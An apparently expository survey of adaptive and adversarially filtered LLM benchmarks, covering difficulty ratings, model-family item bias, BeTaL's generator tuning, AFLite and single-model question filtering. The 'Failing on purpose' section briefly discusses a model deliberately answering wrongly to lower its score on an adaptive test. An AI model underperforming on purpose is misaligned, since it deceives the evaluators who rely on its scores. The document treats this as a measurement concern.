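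Difficulty ratings can also come from human answers. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 38 language models a medical test whose items had been rated this way. Adaptive tests using only 1.3% of the items produced scores that had a correlation of 0.988 with scores from the full pool. This is good evidence that a short test can replace a long one from the same pool, but because both scores relied on the same ratings, it isn't evidence that questions people find hard are also hard for language models.

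### Why one model's weak spots do less harm here

Fluid Benchmarking takes its difficulty ratings from other models, so the target model's weaknesses lower its score but do not change the ratings. It also does not search for weak spots, because it chooses items using only the current estimate and each item's two numbers, not the question's topic. If the model is unexpectedly bad at some items and unexpectedly good at others, much of this averages out. For example, if the model-specific weaknesses, ε, are independent from item to item and have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 50 items has a standard deviation of only about 0.14. Weaknesses that come in clusters, such as a general trouble with geometry, do not average out this way, but the lower score is appropriate if the test is supposed to cover geometry.

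An adaptive test may miss some weaknesses. A strong model quickly moves on to hard items, so nobody learns whether it would have failed an easy one. Linacre recommends occasionally giving an item well outside the person's level to catch these weaknesses. Test builders may also need to ensure that every topic comes up. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 50-item test has to skip at least seven.

### Failing on purpose

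The last section described players who lose deliberately to make a game easier. An adaptive test also gives easier items after a failure, but it lowers the ability estimate at the same time. With the five-item pool above, a model that deliberately failed item A would see its estimate drop to −0.52 and would next get item E, the easiest. If it failed that too, its estimate would drop to −1.32.

Human test-takers found one possible way round this. If an exam lets them change earlier answers, they can deliberately get every question wrong so that they are given very easy ones, then correct all their answers at the end. Gershon and Bergstrom concluded in 1995 that this gains very little even under ideal conditions. One mistake in the corrections leaves the cheater worse off, and forgetting to make them can lower the ability estimate by 8 or more units. But *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to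 Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* (1999) found that the trick sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them, and the testing company ACT (2018) warned that it could inflate them significantly.

A benchmark builder can close this loophole by recording each answer as final, but a model can still lower its score by deliberately answering incorrectly.

### When the pool runs out or gets old

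An adaptive test can only choose from the items it has. Once a model's ability is far above the difficulty of the hardest item, each answer provides almost no information about its ability. If the model is 3 units above an item with a discrimination of 1, it passes 95% of the time, and it takes five or six such items to provide as much information as one item whose difficulty matches the model's ability. At 5 units above, it takes about 38.

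The difficulty ratings are also less precise for the hardest items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of the calibration models solved all get essentially the same maximum difficulty, even though some may be far harder than others. A new model that outperforms the whole calibration group will soon reach these items, and the test will be unable to rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the ratings regularly with answers from newer models. Wang and colleagues go further and add new items to the existing scale when a model falls outside its range.

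Ratings lower down the scale can also go out of date, because newer models may have learned things that older models found hard, or may have seen the questions during training. Li and colleagues tested this with ARC by calibrating on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and testing 322 later ones. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126. This is still small, since the models they studied range from about −3 to 3. However, the later models came from the same leaderboard, so this is weak evidence about how well ratings from 2024 would work for the best models of late 2026.

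### Items that favour one model line

Fixed ratings solve the problem of a single model's weaknesses, but groups of models can share a weakness. Psychometricians say an item functions differently between two groups if members of equal ability have different chances of passing it. In the terms used here, part of ε is the same for every model in a line.

The mix of models in the calibration group then matters a great deal. Suppose an item is 0.5 units harder than average for models descended from Meta's Llama and 0.5 units easier for those descended from Alibaba's Qwen. If the calibration group had equal numbers of each, the item's rating would be about 0. If 80% were Llama descendants, the rating would be about 0.3, and a Qwen descendant would get extra credit for passing an item that is easy for Qwen descendants. Even a large calibration group can be lopsided. The ATLAS data for ARC included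 321 models from the Mixtral family alone.

Most item ratings seem to carry over to other lines of models. When Li and colleagues left all the Mixtral models out of calibration and tested them afterwards, the error in estimated ability was 0.091 with the strictest stopping rule, compared with 0.084 for a random split. With the two looser rules, the error was slightly lower than for the random split. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which based its ratings on 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google and then tested a Mixtral, a Qwen and an Amazon Nova model. Adaptive selection beat random selection in seven of nine comparisons, which is encouraging, but three models are too few to be conclusive.

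But difficulty ratings that work on average can still be wrong for many individual questions. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Justin Li, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in which Hansol Lee and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen descendants with equal total scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions functioned very differently for the two lines. Lee's team then sorted held-out questions by two features that predicted which line a question would favour. On the reasoning benchmarks BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, the two lines were nearly tied, but selecting questions by these features could give either line a lead of 6 to 11 points.

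Some of these differences may be real differences in skill. If one line is better at mathematics and the other at language, two models with the same total will do well on different questions. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They first accounted for models having many different skills, then looked for items that still favoured one of five model families. They kept the half of each benchmark that showed the least favouritism, while preserving its mix of topics and difficulty. They selected items using models from half of the publishers and ranked models from the other half, so that the same answers were not used for both steps.

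Only 2.5–4.2% of pairs of models from different families switched places in the overall rankings, but pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other switched much more often.

| Benchmark | Close pairs that switched, least-favouritism items | Close pairs that switched, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
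| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, close pairs kept their original order barely more than half the time. The random column shows how much of the switching came from using fewer items, which on WinoGrande was all of it. Family differences do not fully explain the rest, because close pairs from the same family also switched more often than with random items, though the effect was stronger between families. Models with a shared base can differ too. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two derivatives of Llama-3-70B whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard were only seven correct answers apart out of 5,761, but whose results differed from task to task.

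Zheng and Yang found that no model family gained consistently across benchmarks, so a simple correction in favour of Llama or Qwen would not fix the problem. They suggest that anyone reporting a lead of less than one point should also show that the lead holds when the questions change.

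## BeTaL: tuning a task generator until a model scores at a set level

An adaptive test stops working well once a model is too strong for the hardest items in its pool. A program that generates problems doesn't have this limit, because its user can change the settings to get harder ones. In October 2025, Dsouza and colleagues at Snorkel AI introduced BeTaL (Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop), which automates those changes. As Hamlet does for a game player, BeTaL tracks one model's results and adjusts the problems to bring those results closer to a target.

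### An idea from training agents

BeTaL grew out of unsupervised environment design, a method for training AI agents. A program arranges the agent's environment, such as a maze with movable walls, so that the agent always has something to learn. Rewarding the program whenever the agent fails would not work, because the program could build a maze with no exit.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) describes a solution called PAIRED, which adds a second agent and rewards the program for the difference between the two agents' results. If the second agent succeeds 80% of the time and the learner 20%, the difference is 60 percentage points. If the maze has no exit, both agents score zero and the program gets no reward. As the learner improves, the program has to build harder mazes to keep the difference large.

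Dsouza and colleagues kept the adjustable environment but dropped the training and the second agent. They don't need a second agent to rule out impossible problems, because a model could never pass half of a set of impossible problems. But tasks that suit training may not suit testing. If a training program finds something the learner is oddly bad at, the learner can practise it. In a test, focusing on that weakness makes the model look worse than equally capable rivals.

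### Three problem generators

BeTaL needs a program that can produce problems together with their correct answers. Dsouza and colleagues used three.

| Task | Main settings | Problems per tuning round | Fresh problems at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic sequences | Which three operations to use, number of steps (5–10), size of the starting number, whole numbers or decimals | 10 | 75 |
| Spatial reasoning | Board width (5–100), allowed moves and rotations, up to 15 actions of each of four kinds | 250 | 500 |
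| Airline bookings | Number of actions (1–6), passengers (1–3) and bags (0–3), cabin, direct or connecting flights | 30 | 50 |

In the arithmetic task, the model has to find a sequence of operations that turns a starting number into a final number. "Add" means adding the number to itself, and "multiply" means multiplying it by itself. For example, the model can get from 2.446 to 4.424 by doubling three times and then taking the square root. The grader runs the model's sequence and checks whether it produces the final number.

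The spatial task describes a square board with two particles on it, then lists moves and rotations. The model has to work out where something ends up or which way it faces. One sample problem lists five actions and asks for the board's final location. The board ends up where it started, because the actions rotate it but never move it. Problems made with the same settings can therefore vary widely in difficulty, and BeTaL controls only the average.

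The airline task extends τ-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. The model searches for flights and makes bookings, and it passes if the booking database ends up in the correct state.

### A tuning run on the spatial task

Rotating the board makes a spatial problem much harder because it changes both particles' positions and directions, whereas rotating a single particle changes only the direction it faces. For example, if the board rotates 90 degrees anticlockwise about its centre, a particle at (3.5, 3.5) facing west moves to (−3.5, 3.5) and faces south.

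The table shows how a run with a goal of 75% might start. The first row uses settings that xAI's Grok 4 proposed for this goal. The later settings and all the pass rates are invented.

| Round | Board width | Board rotations | Rotations per particle | Moves per particle | Pass rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 58% | 17 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 86% | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 77% | 2 |
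| 4 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 71% | 4 |

Round 1 shows that the problems are too hard, so the designer (the language model that proposes settings) stops the board from rotating. The problems are then too easy, so the designer makes the particles do more. Round 3 comes close to the target, and the larger board in round 4 overshoots it slightly. If no later round comes closer, the algorithm returns round 3's settings after ten rounds, and the program uses them to generate 500 new problems.

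Dsouza and colleagues found a similar pattern in real runs. Designers usually started with high values and gradually adjusted them. For easier goals, they chose smaller boards and cut the board's own actions to almost none. For the 25% goal, they tended to choose large boards with many kinds of action.

### How close the pass rates came

The target model was o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The designer models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. Dsouza and colleagues ran each experiment three times for each of the four goal scores (25%, 50%, 75% and 90%).

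The researchers compared BeTaL with simpler methods. Random search tries random settings about half the time, and otherwise makes small changes to settings that came within 10 points of the goal. In "best proposal", the designer suggests several settings without learning how earlier ones performed, and the researchers keep whichever brings o4-mini closest to the goal. Each cell in the table gives the average gap from the goal in percentage points, first during tuning and then on fresh problems.

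| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeTaL, GPT-5 | 5.8, 9.0 | 0.4, 5.3 | 5.3, 13.2 |
| BeTaL, Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.5, 11.8 | 3.8, 7.4 | 5.0, 7.7 |
| BeTaL, Grok 4 | 4.2, 8.3 | 1.4, 5.0 | 3.9, 10.3 |
| Random search | 15.8, 13.1 | 6.6, 8.4 | 18.3, 21.3 |
| Best proposal, GPT-5 | 8.3, 11.7 | 28.3, 30.3 | 12.5, 20.8 |
| Best proposal, Claude Opus 4.1 | 20.0, 18.9 | 26.9, 31.1 | 3.6, 10.0 |
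| Best proposal, Grok 4 | 20.0, 21.4 | 25.4, 29.8 | 15.0, 18.5 |

On new problems, BeTaL came closer to the target score than random search on every task, and closer than the best-proposal method when both used the same designer. Dsouza and colleagues describe this as a two- to fourfold improvement over the alternatives. But random search missed the target by only 1.6 times as much as the best BeTaL designer on arithmetic, and 1.7 times as much on spatial reasoning.

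Feedback mattered most on the spatial task. Without it, all three designers missed the goal by about 30 points, far more than random search did. On arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well when it chose settings once (an average gap of 11.7 points) as after ten rounds of BeTaL.

On the spatial and airline tasks, the largest gaps came at the 90% goal, which Dsouza and colleagues attributed to the tasks being hard to begin with. If even the easiest settings are too hard for a model, no designer can raise its score to 90%. On the arithmetic task, where some problems have trivial solutions, the largest gaps came at the 25% goal.

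### Why the gap grew on new problems

In eight of the nine combinations of designer and task, BeTaL's gap was larger on fresh problems than during tuning. With GPT-5 as the designer, it grew from 0.4 to 5.3 points on the spatial task and from 5.3 to 13.2 on the airline task. Choosing the best of ten noisy measurements tends to produce this kind of growth.

Suppose the goal on the airline task is 50%, but all ten rounds use settings at which o4-mini would pass 60% of problems in the long run. The true gap is 10 points in every round. But each round has only 30 problems, so the measured pass rate has a standard error of about 9 points. A given round has about an 8% chance of scoring exactly 15 out of 30, and at least one of the ten rounds will do so 56% of the time. On average, the round that scores closest to the goal seems to miss it by only 1.7 points.

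The algorithm keeps that round because its measured gap was small by chance, but that luck does not carry over to new problems. The same settings would have an average measured gap of about 10.5 points on 50 fresh problems, so the gap measured during tuning was too low.

This effect is known as the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the rewrites that scored best. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the model's accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Their loop reused the same items in every round, whereas BeTaL generates new ones, so these figures don't apply directly to BeTaL, but larger batches should reduce the effect in both cases.

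The spatial task already used 250 problems per round, so luck probably doesn't explain all of its growth. Dsouza and colleagues report the fresh gap for GPT-5 as 5.3 ± 12.8 points, a 95% interval that extends well below zero even though a gap cannot be negative. Its width suggests that one of the four goals had a much larger gap than the others. For example, gaps of 1.3 points on three goals and 17.4 on the fourth would give almost exactly these figures. The outlier is most likely the 90% goal, since it had the largest gaps on this task.

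The other intervals are wide too. On the airline task, GPT-5's fresh gap was 13.2 ± 10.3 points and random search's was 21.3 ± 10.6. BeTaL's lead across many comparisons is better evidence that it works than any single figure, although the comparisons are not independent.

Part of each gap comes from the small number of test problems. Even with perfect settings, the measured pass rate on 50 fresh airline problems would miss the goal by about 5 points on average. A batch of ten arithmetic problems cannot have a pass rate of exactly 25% or 75%, so the average gap during tuning could not fall below 2.5 points.

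The paper's main results come from new problems, so the winner's curse does not make them look better than they are, but it can still lead BeTaL to return the wrong settings. A builder could reduce that risk by retesting the best three or four rounds on new problems before choosing one, and could then measure the final pass rate on another new set. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items were enough to remove the average bias from a reported improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

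### Did BeTaL find o4-mini's weak spots?

To see whether the tests suited other models, Dsouza and colleagues gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models performed much like o4-mini on the airline task. On the other two tasks, their scores were further from the requested pass rates, but they still did worse on the tests designed to be harder. The researchers call this strong evidence that the tests measure fundamental abilities "rather than exploiting model-specific weaknesses".

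The results rule out the worst case, in which the problems are hard only for o4-mini. But a test can be partly unfair to o4-mini and still follow the same trend. Lowering a model's pass rate from 90% to 25% takes 3.3 units on the Rasch scale. Suppose half of this comes from general difficulty and half from a weakness particular to o4-mini. A rival of equal ability without the weakness would fall from 90% to 63%. Both models would score lower on the harder test, but the rival would look far more capable.

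The larger gaps on the spatial and arithmetic tasks are also ambiguous. If o4-mini passes 50% of a test and another model passes 70%, the other model may be 0.85 units more capable, or o4-mini may have a weakness of that size. An independent measure of the two models' abilities would help distinguish between these explanations.

Three models are also too few to show that a test ranks models sensibly. There are only six ways to order them, so a random ranking would be right one time in six. All three could share a weakness, too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one dataset, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though they have no publicly known connection.

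### Reasons to expect few quirks

BeTaL's design supports the researchers' claim better than the transfer results do. Every round has new problems, and the designer receives only the settings and pass rates from earlier rounds, not the model's mistakes. In the spatial task, the designer's instructions call for a test on which "an average language model" would reach the goal, so its first guess should reflect what is hard for models in general.

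The search is also short. The spatial settings allow roughly two trillion combinations, and some may well expose a strange weakness, but a designer with ten tries is unlikely to find one by chance. Because the settings are easy to understand, anyone can check what made a test hard. The changes Dsouza and colleagues observed were sensible, such as larger boards and more actions.

### How a simple setting can still single out one model

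Models can differ sharply on a single operation. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) asked models to reflict grids of text. On the five smallest grids, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got 6% and 14% right, while Claude got 62% without extended thinking and 70% with it. On the five largest, all of them scored zero. Larger grids were harder for every model, but the OpenAI models already struggled with reflection on small ones. BeTaL's spatial task has no reflections. If it did, a designer could use a few on a small board to make GPT-4o fail while Claude still did fairly well.

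More direct evidence comes from another puzzle generator, whose results cover two of the models in BeTaL's transfer test. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) generates logic puzzles in which a series of statements changes people's clothes, locations and other attributes, followed by a question about one person. It has three settings: the complexity of the puzzle, the number of statements, and the share of statements about that person. The researchers estimated separately how strongly each setting affected each model.

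The share of relevant statements made a clear difference to o4-mini, which found the puzzles hardest when about half the statements were relevant. According to the fitted formula, raising the share from 5% to 47% makes a puzzle about 1.1 units harder for o4-mini, enough to lower a 75% pass rate to 49%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same change would lower it only to about 69%, and the effect was not statistically significant. (This doesn't prove that the two models differ, since the estimate for Gemini may be imprecise.)

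Gemini, by contrast, ran out of room for its reasoning on 280 of 350 puzzles when they had 250 statements. A designer tuning the test to Gemini could reach a low pass rate just by making the puzzles longer, and the result would depend heavily on how much text Gemini uses to work through a problem. A designer tuning it to o4-mini might add distracting statements instead. The two designers would end up with different tests, even though both changed simple settings with obvious meanings.

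The required answer format can also affect a model's score. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), Pan, Liao and colleagues compared models on text descriptions of household scenes. In English, GPT-4o scored 93% at writing out a structured map of the scene and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32%, but Gemini was better at tracking how actions changed the scene, scoring 61% to GPT-4o's 52%. BeTaL's spatial task also requires structured answers, so a low score there may partly reflect trouble with the format.

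The designer's reasoning can also lead to odd tests. On the arithmetic task, o4-mini passed every problem in Grok 4's early rounds, although the goal was 25%. Grok 4 responded by proposing eight squarings in a row, which would turn a starting number of 40 into a 411-digit number. The solution is just to keep squaring, so a model might fail because it could not handle such long numbers, not because it could not work out the operations.

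Adding more settings gives a designer more to exploit. Dsouza and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 invent settings for the airline task, and it suggested varying how cooperative customers are and whether they state their preferences openly. With these settings, BeTaL came as close as 1.1 points to the harder goals but missed the easier ones by as much as 24 points. A model might now fail because it deals badly with rude customers, even if it books flights well. Whether this counts as a quirk depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

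To test the transfer claim properly, researchers would need more models, with abilities already estimated from other tests, and could then compare their scores on each kind of operation. If o4-mini did much worse on board rotations than models of similar ability, and the designer had added many board rotations, the benchmark would partly measure that weakness.

### Setting difficulty between two models

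A later system, *Ask-E*, brings back the idea of a second agent. Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) use it to test how well a language model can write mathematics questions that exactly one of two other models answers correctly. They argue that with only one model, the target for a single question is too easy to meet, because a trivial question will make the model succeed and an impossible one will make it fail. BeTaL also bases its target on one model, but it avoids this weakness by aiming for a pass rate over many problems.

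In Ask-E, the question writer tries four questions on both models before writing a final one. The best writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 44.9% of sessions, compared with 16.3% without the trial questions, which helped it tailor the final question to the pair.

In one session, for example, this tailoring began after the weaker model failed a problem about counting strings that avoid a certain sequence of letters. The writer stated in its notes that it would exploit this gap, and it made its final question another problem of the same kind. The weaker model failed again, while the other model answered correctly. Unlike BeTaL's designer, the writer could see the answers to individual questions, which makes it much easier to find a particular weakness.

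Even so, the questions usually favoured the more capable model. When only one model in a pair answered one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions correctly, it was the weaker model just 8.8% of the time. The figure was 3.1% when one model had fewer than 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other had more than 8 billion. Reversals were more common between models of similar ability, where a small weakness specific to one model can change which does better.

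## Question sets filtered against a single model

BeTaL needs a program that can write new problems. A builder who has only a collection of existing questions can filter it instead, most simply by keeping the ones that one model gets wrong. This takes little effort and guarantees that the new test will be hard for that model. How hard it is for other models depends on how often they fail the same questions.

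### Two equal models and one filter

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions. Each fails 300, so both score 70%, and 180 of the failures are shared. If a builder keeps only the 300 questions A failed, A's recorded answers score 0% on the new test, while B scores 40% because it passed 120 of them. If the builder keeps B's failures instead, B scores 0% and A scores 40%. The filtered test therefore favors whichever model the builder did not filter against, even though both had the same score on the original questions.

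The size of B's lead depends on the overlap.

| Failures A and B share | B's score on A's failures |
|---|---|
| 90 | 70% |
| 180 | 40% |
| 270 | 10% |
| 300 | 0% |

Suppose models A and B each fail 300 of 1,000 questions, and a filtered test keeps only the 300 that A fails. If A's failures were unrelated to B's, B would fail about 90 of those questions. It would score about 70%, the same as on the full set, so the filtered test would be harder only for A. If both models failed the same 300 questions, the test would be equally hard for both.

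Leading models fall between these extremes. *FinGREAT* (2026) compares 44 models on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each failed on 35 passages, and 27 of those were the same. If their failures were unrelated, they would have shared only two or three, so many of the same passages are hard for both models. But on a test made of Fable's 35 failures, Astra would still score 23% and Fable would score 0%.

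Related models probably share more errors than unrelated ones. On one leaderboard studied in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and having the same base architecture added about 8. If related models also tend to fail the same questions, filtering against one model will lower their scores more than those of unrelated models.

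### Failures that were bad luck

A's score of 0% applies only to the answers the builder recorded. Suppose A always fails 200 of the 1,000 questions, always passes 600, and passes each of the other 200 half the time. On the first attempt it fails about 300, including about 100 of those it passes half the time. If A tries those 300 again, it will pass about 50 of them and score about 17%.

In general, if p is A's chance of passing a question, the filter keeps that question with probability 1 − p, and A then passes it on a new attempt with probability p. A's expected new score is therefore

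sum of p(1 − p) / sum of (1 − p)

with both sums taken over the original questions. If p were 70% for every question, A would score 70% again, and the filter would have achieved nothing except a smaller test.

*PhysUniBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate physics problems, ran the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B 16 times on each problem. It dropped the problems the model solved every time, turned those it never solved into multiple-choice questions, and then sorted all the remaining problems into five difficulty levels by the model's pass rate. Repeating the test 16 times removes most of the effect of chance, but both the choice of problems and the difficulty levels still depend on Qwen's particular weaknesses.

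### AFLite and its 18 adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied what happens to a test when the filtering model changes. They called this model the adversary. Their filter was a version of AFLite, an algorithm that other researchers had introduced when building WinoGrande, one of the six benchmarks used in Fluid Benchmarking. It works as follows:

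1. Train the adversary briefly on the task, then use it to turn each question into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random part of the training data, to predict the answer from these numbers.
3. Remove every test question that at least 75% of the classifiers get right.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions until a round finds few easy ones.

The 64 classifiers make the result less dependent on luck, but they all work from numbers produced by the same adversary model. A question is kept if its answer is hard for the classifiers to predict from those numbers.

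Phang and colleagues used each of 18 language models as both an adversary and a test-taker. None had more than about 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They filtered four datasets: MNLI, SNLI, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. In the first two, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

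Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest adversary, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less and mostly stayed far above chance. The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better as the adversaries got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models share simple rules of thumb, so filtering with a weak adversary keeps the questions that break those rules. A strong adversary answers those questions correctly, which removes them from the test.

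The models' ranking changed with the adversary. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but on MNLI and SNLI the strongest adversaries disrupted this pattern. Almost all models fell, typically by several places, and none rose when the adversary shared their pretrained base, the general-purpose model from which both had been trained for the task. The researchers had trained the models being tested separately from the adversaries, so these drops came from weaknesses in the shared base and not just from the mistakes recorded for one trained copy.

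Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the unstable rankings, which is that scores near chance are mostly noise. Suppose a filtered test has 1,000 three-way questions, and two models can only guess on 900 of them. On the remaining 100, one model gets 90 right and the other gets 80. Their expected total scores are 39% and 38%, and lucky guesses will put the weaker model ahead about three times in ten.

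Noise probably accounts for much of the disorder on MNLI and SNLI, where all the scores ended up between 35% and 45%. It does not explain the losses from a shared base, because noise should move a mid-ranked model up about as often as down, and these models moved only down.

### Questions that people disagree about

The filter also tended to keep questions with disputed answers. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and the datasets' creators had accepted a label if at least three agreed on it. In the full MNLI set, 88.5% of labels matched the accepted one on average. Among the questions left by the strongest adversary, the average was 73.2%. Since every question had at least 60% agreement, at least two thirds of those left must have had at least one dissenter.

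Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Any filter that keeps the questions a model fails will collect mislabelled ones, because a good model's correct answers to them are marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer key, and a model fails all 20 along with 10% of the rest. The filter keeps 118 questions, and the mislabelled share rises from 2% to 17%. Fluid Benchmarking lowered the share of mislabelled questions.

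Disputed questions can still be useful if the scoring allows for disagreement. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these questions and asking models to predict how people's answers will split.

### Questions written to fool a model

A builder can also ask people to write new questions against a model instead of filtering old ones. The writers see the model's answers and keep trying until it fails. Phang and colleagues looked at two datasets made this way. ANLI has three rounds of sentence pairs, the first written against BERT-Large and the other two against RoBERTa-Large. AdversarialQA contains reading questions written separately against each of three models.

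On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance because the writers had collected pairs on which RoBERTa tends towards a particular wrong answer. Difficulty alone can't explain its score, since guessing would get a third of the pairs right. Phang and colleagues drew only tentative conclusions from these datasets because just two of their 18 models had served as adversaries in them.

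In *Beat the AI*, which introduced AdversarialQA, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the dataset's difficulty came from chance. They retrained each adversary ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models had matched none of the correct answers exactly, but the retrained versions of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa matched 12%, 19% and 16% on average, so some failures were specific to one training run. Most of the difficulty remained, since the original models had matched 66%, 83% and 87% on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test.

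They also trained new copies on SQuAD and all three sets of adversarial questions together. The table gives the share of exact matches.

| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Written against BiDAF | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| Written against BERT | 52.1% | 55.1% |
| Written against RoBERTa | 43.0% | 41.6% |

This is a mild version of what happened to models A and B. RoBERTa led by 2.1 points on questions written against BiDAF and by 3.0 points on those written against BERT, but trailed by 1.4 points on those written against RoBERTa itself. The effect is probably small because the tested models were new copies that had been trained on questions of the same kind.

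A test aimed at a weak model can quickly go out of date. RoBERTa scored 59.8% on the questions written against BiDAF, already close to the 62.6% scored by people without special expertise.

### Ranking artifacts

Bowman, a co-author of the AFLite study, is more critical of such test sets in the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. Bowman defines a ranking artifact as a predictable pattern in model rankings that does not come from the models' ability. Anyone who knows that a test consists of one model's failures can predict that this model will score zero and similar models will do badly.

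Bowman argues that the scores are no better as absolute measures. A benchmark builder could collect questions that a particular person gets wrong, and that person would score 0% on them however competent they were. Bowman worries that people will take such scores as evidence that AI systems can't do a task, and so fail to prepare for the effects of systems that can.

Bowman recommends using models' failures for training or for identifying which skills need testing. The test itself should be a representative sample of the task, written by careful people and thoroughly checked, even if that makes it smaller.

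Bowman's argument about absolute scores is convincing. The argument about rankings is strong for the adversary and related models, but Bowman goes too far in concluding that these tests cannot measure relative performance at all. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to score higher after filtering. For models unrelated to the adversary, the reliability of the rankings depends largely on how much their failures overlap with the adversary's and how far their scores stay above chance.

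### A judges' exam that models can pass without the questions

A filter can also target a specific flaw. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from the qualifying exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. In some, the correct option is recognisable without the question. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which is not the wording used in the law.

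Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each question's answer options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed every item it got right at least five times. Guessing would do that well only 2.7% of the time. Haiku's accuracy without the questions fell from 38.3% on the full set to 20.4% on the 8,128 remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the remaining items, also without the questions.

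A model can also score above 25% by favouring one answer position. The correct answer was option A in 29.0% of the remaining items, B in 24.5%, C in 24.1% and D in 22.3%. For each model, Ovcharov multiplied these shares by how often the model chose each position and added up the results to get the score it would achieve from position bias alone. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose A 92% of the time, which is enough to score 28.7%.

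| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position habit | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

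Ovcharov tested twelve other models, and all of them came within 1.6 points of what their habits would earn.

In a second check, Ovcharov put the correct answer to 400 of the items in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content of the options is right in each position exactly as often as it chooses that position, so its four scores must add up to 100%. GPT-5.6's scores added up to 201%, an average of about 50% per position.

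Most other models could also answer many of the items Haiku removed without seeing the questions. Eleven of twelve scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of them. On the items Haiku left in, most of these models could only guess from habit. The filter failed against stronger models, probably because they know more law. With the questions visible, GPT-5.6 got 95.8% of a sample of the remaining items right, while Haiku got 57.5%.

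The result also shows some sign of Haiku's own preferences. Haiku scored below what its position habit alone would give because the filter had kept items on which it prefers a wrong option, much as the ANLI writers did with RoBERTa. Models that agreed with Haiku's choices more often also had larger drops in score after filtering, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation falls to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers barely depended on the content of the options.

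Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the exam has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested for this by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording 8.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 6.4% of the time, but neither was better at guessing the answers to those items. Memorisation is therefore unlikely, though not ruled out.

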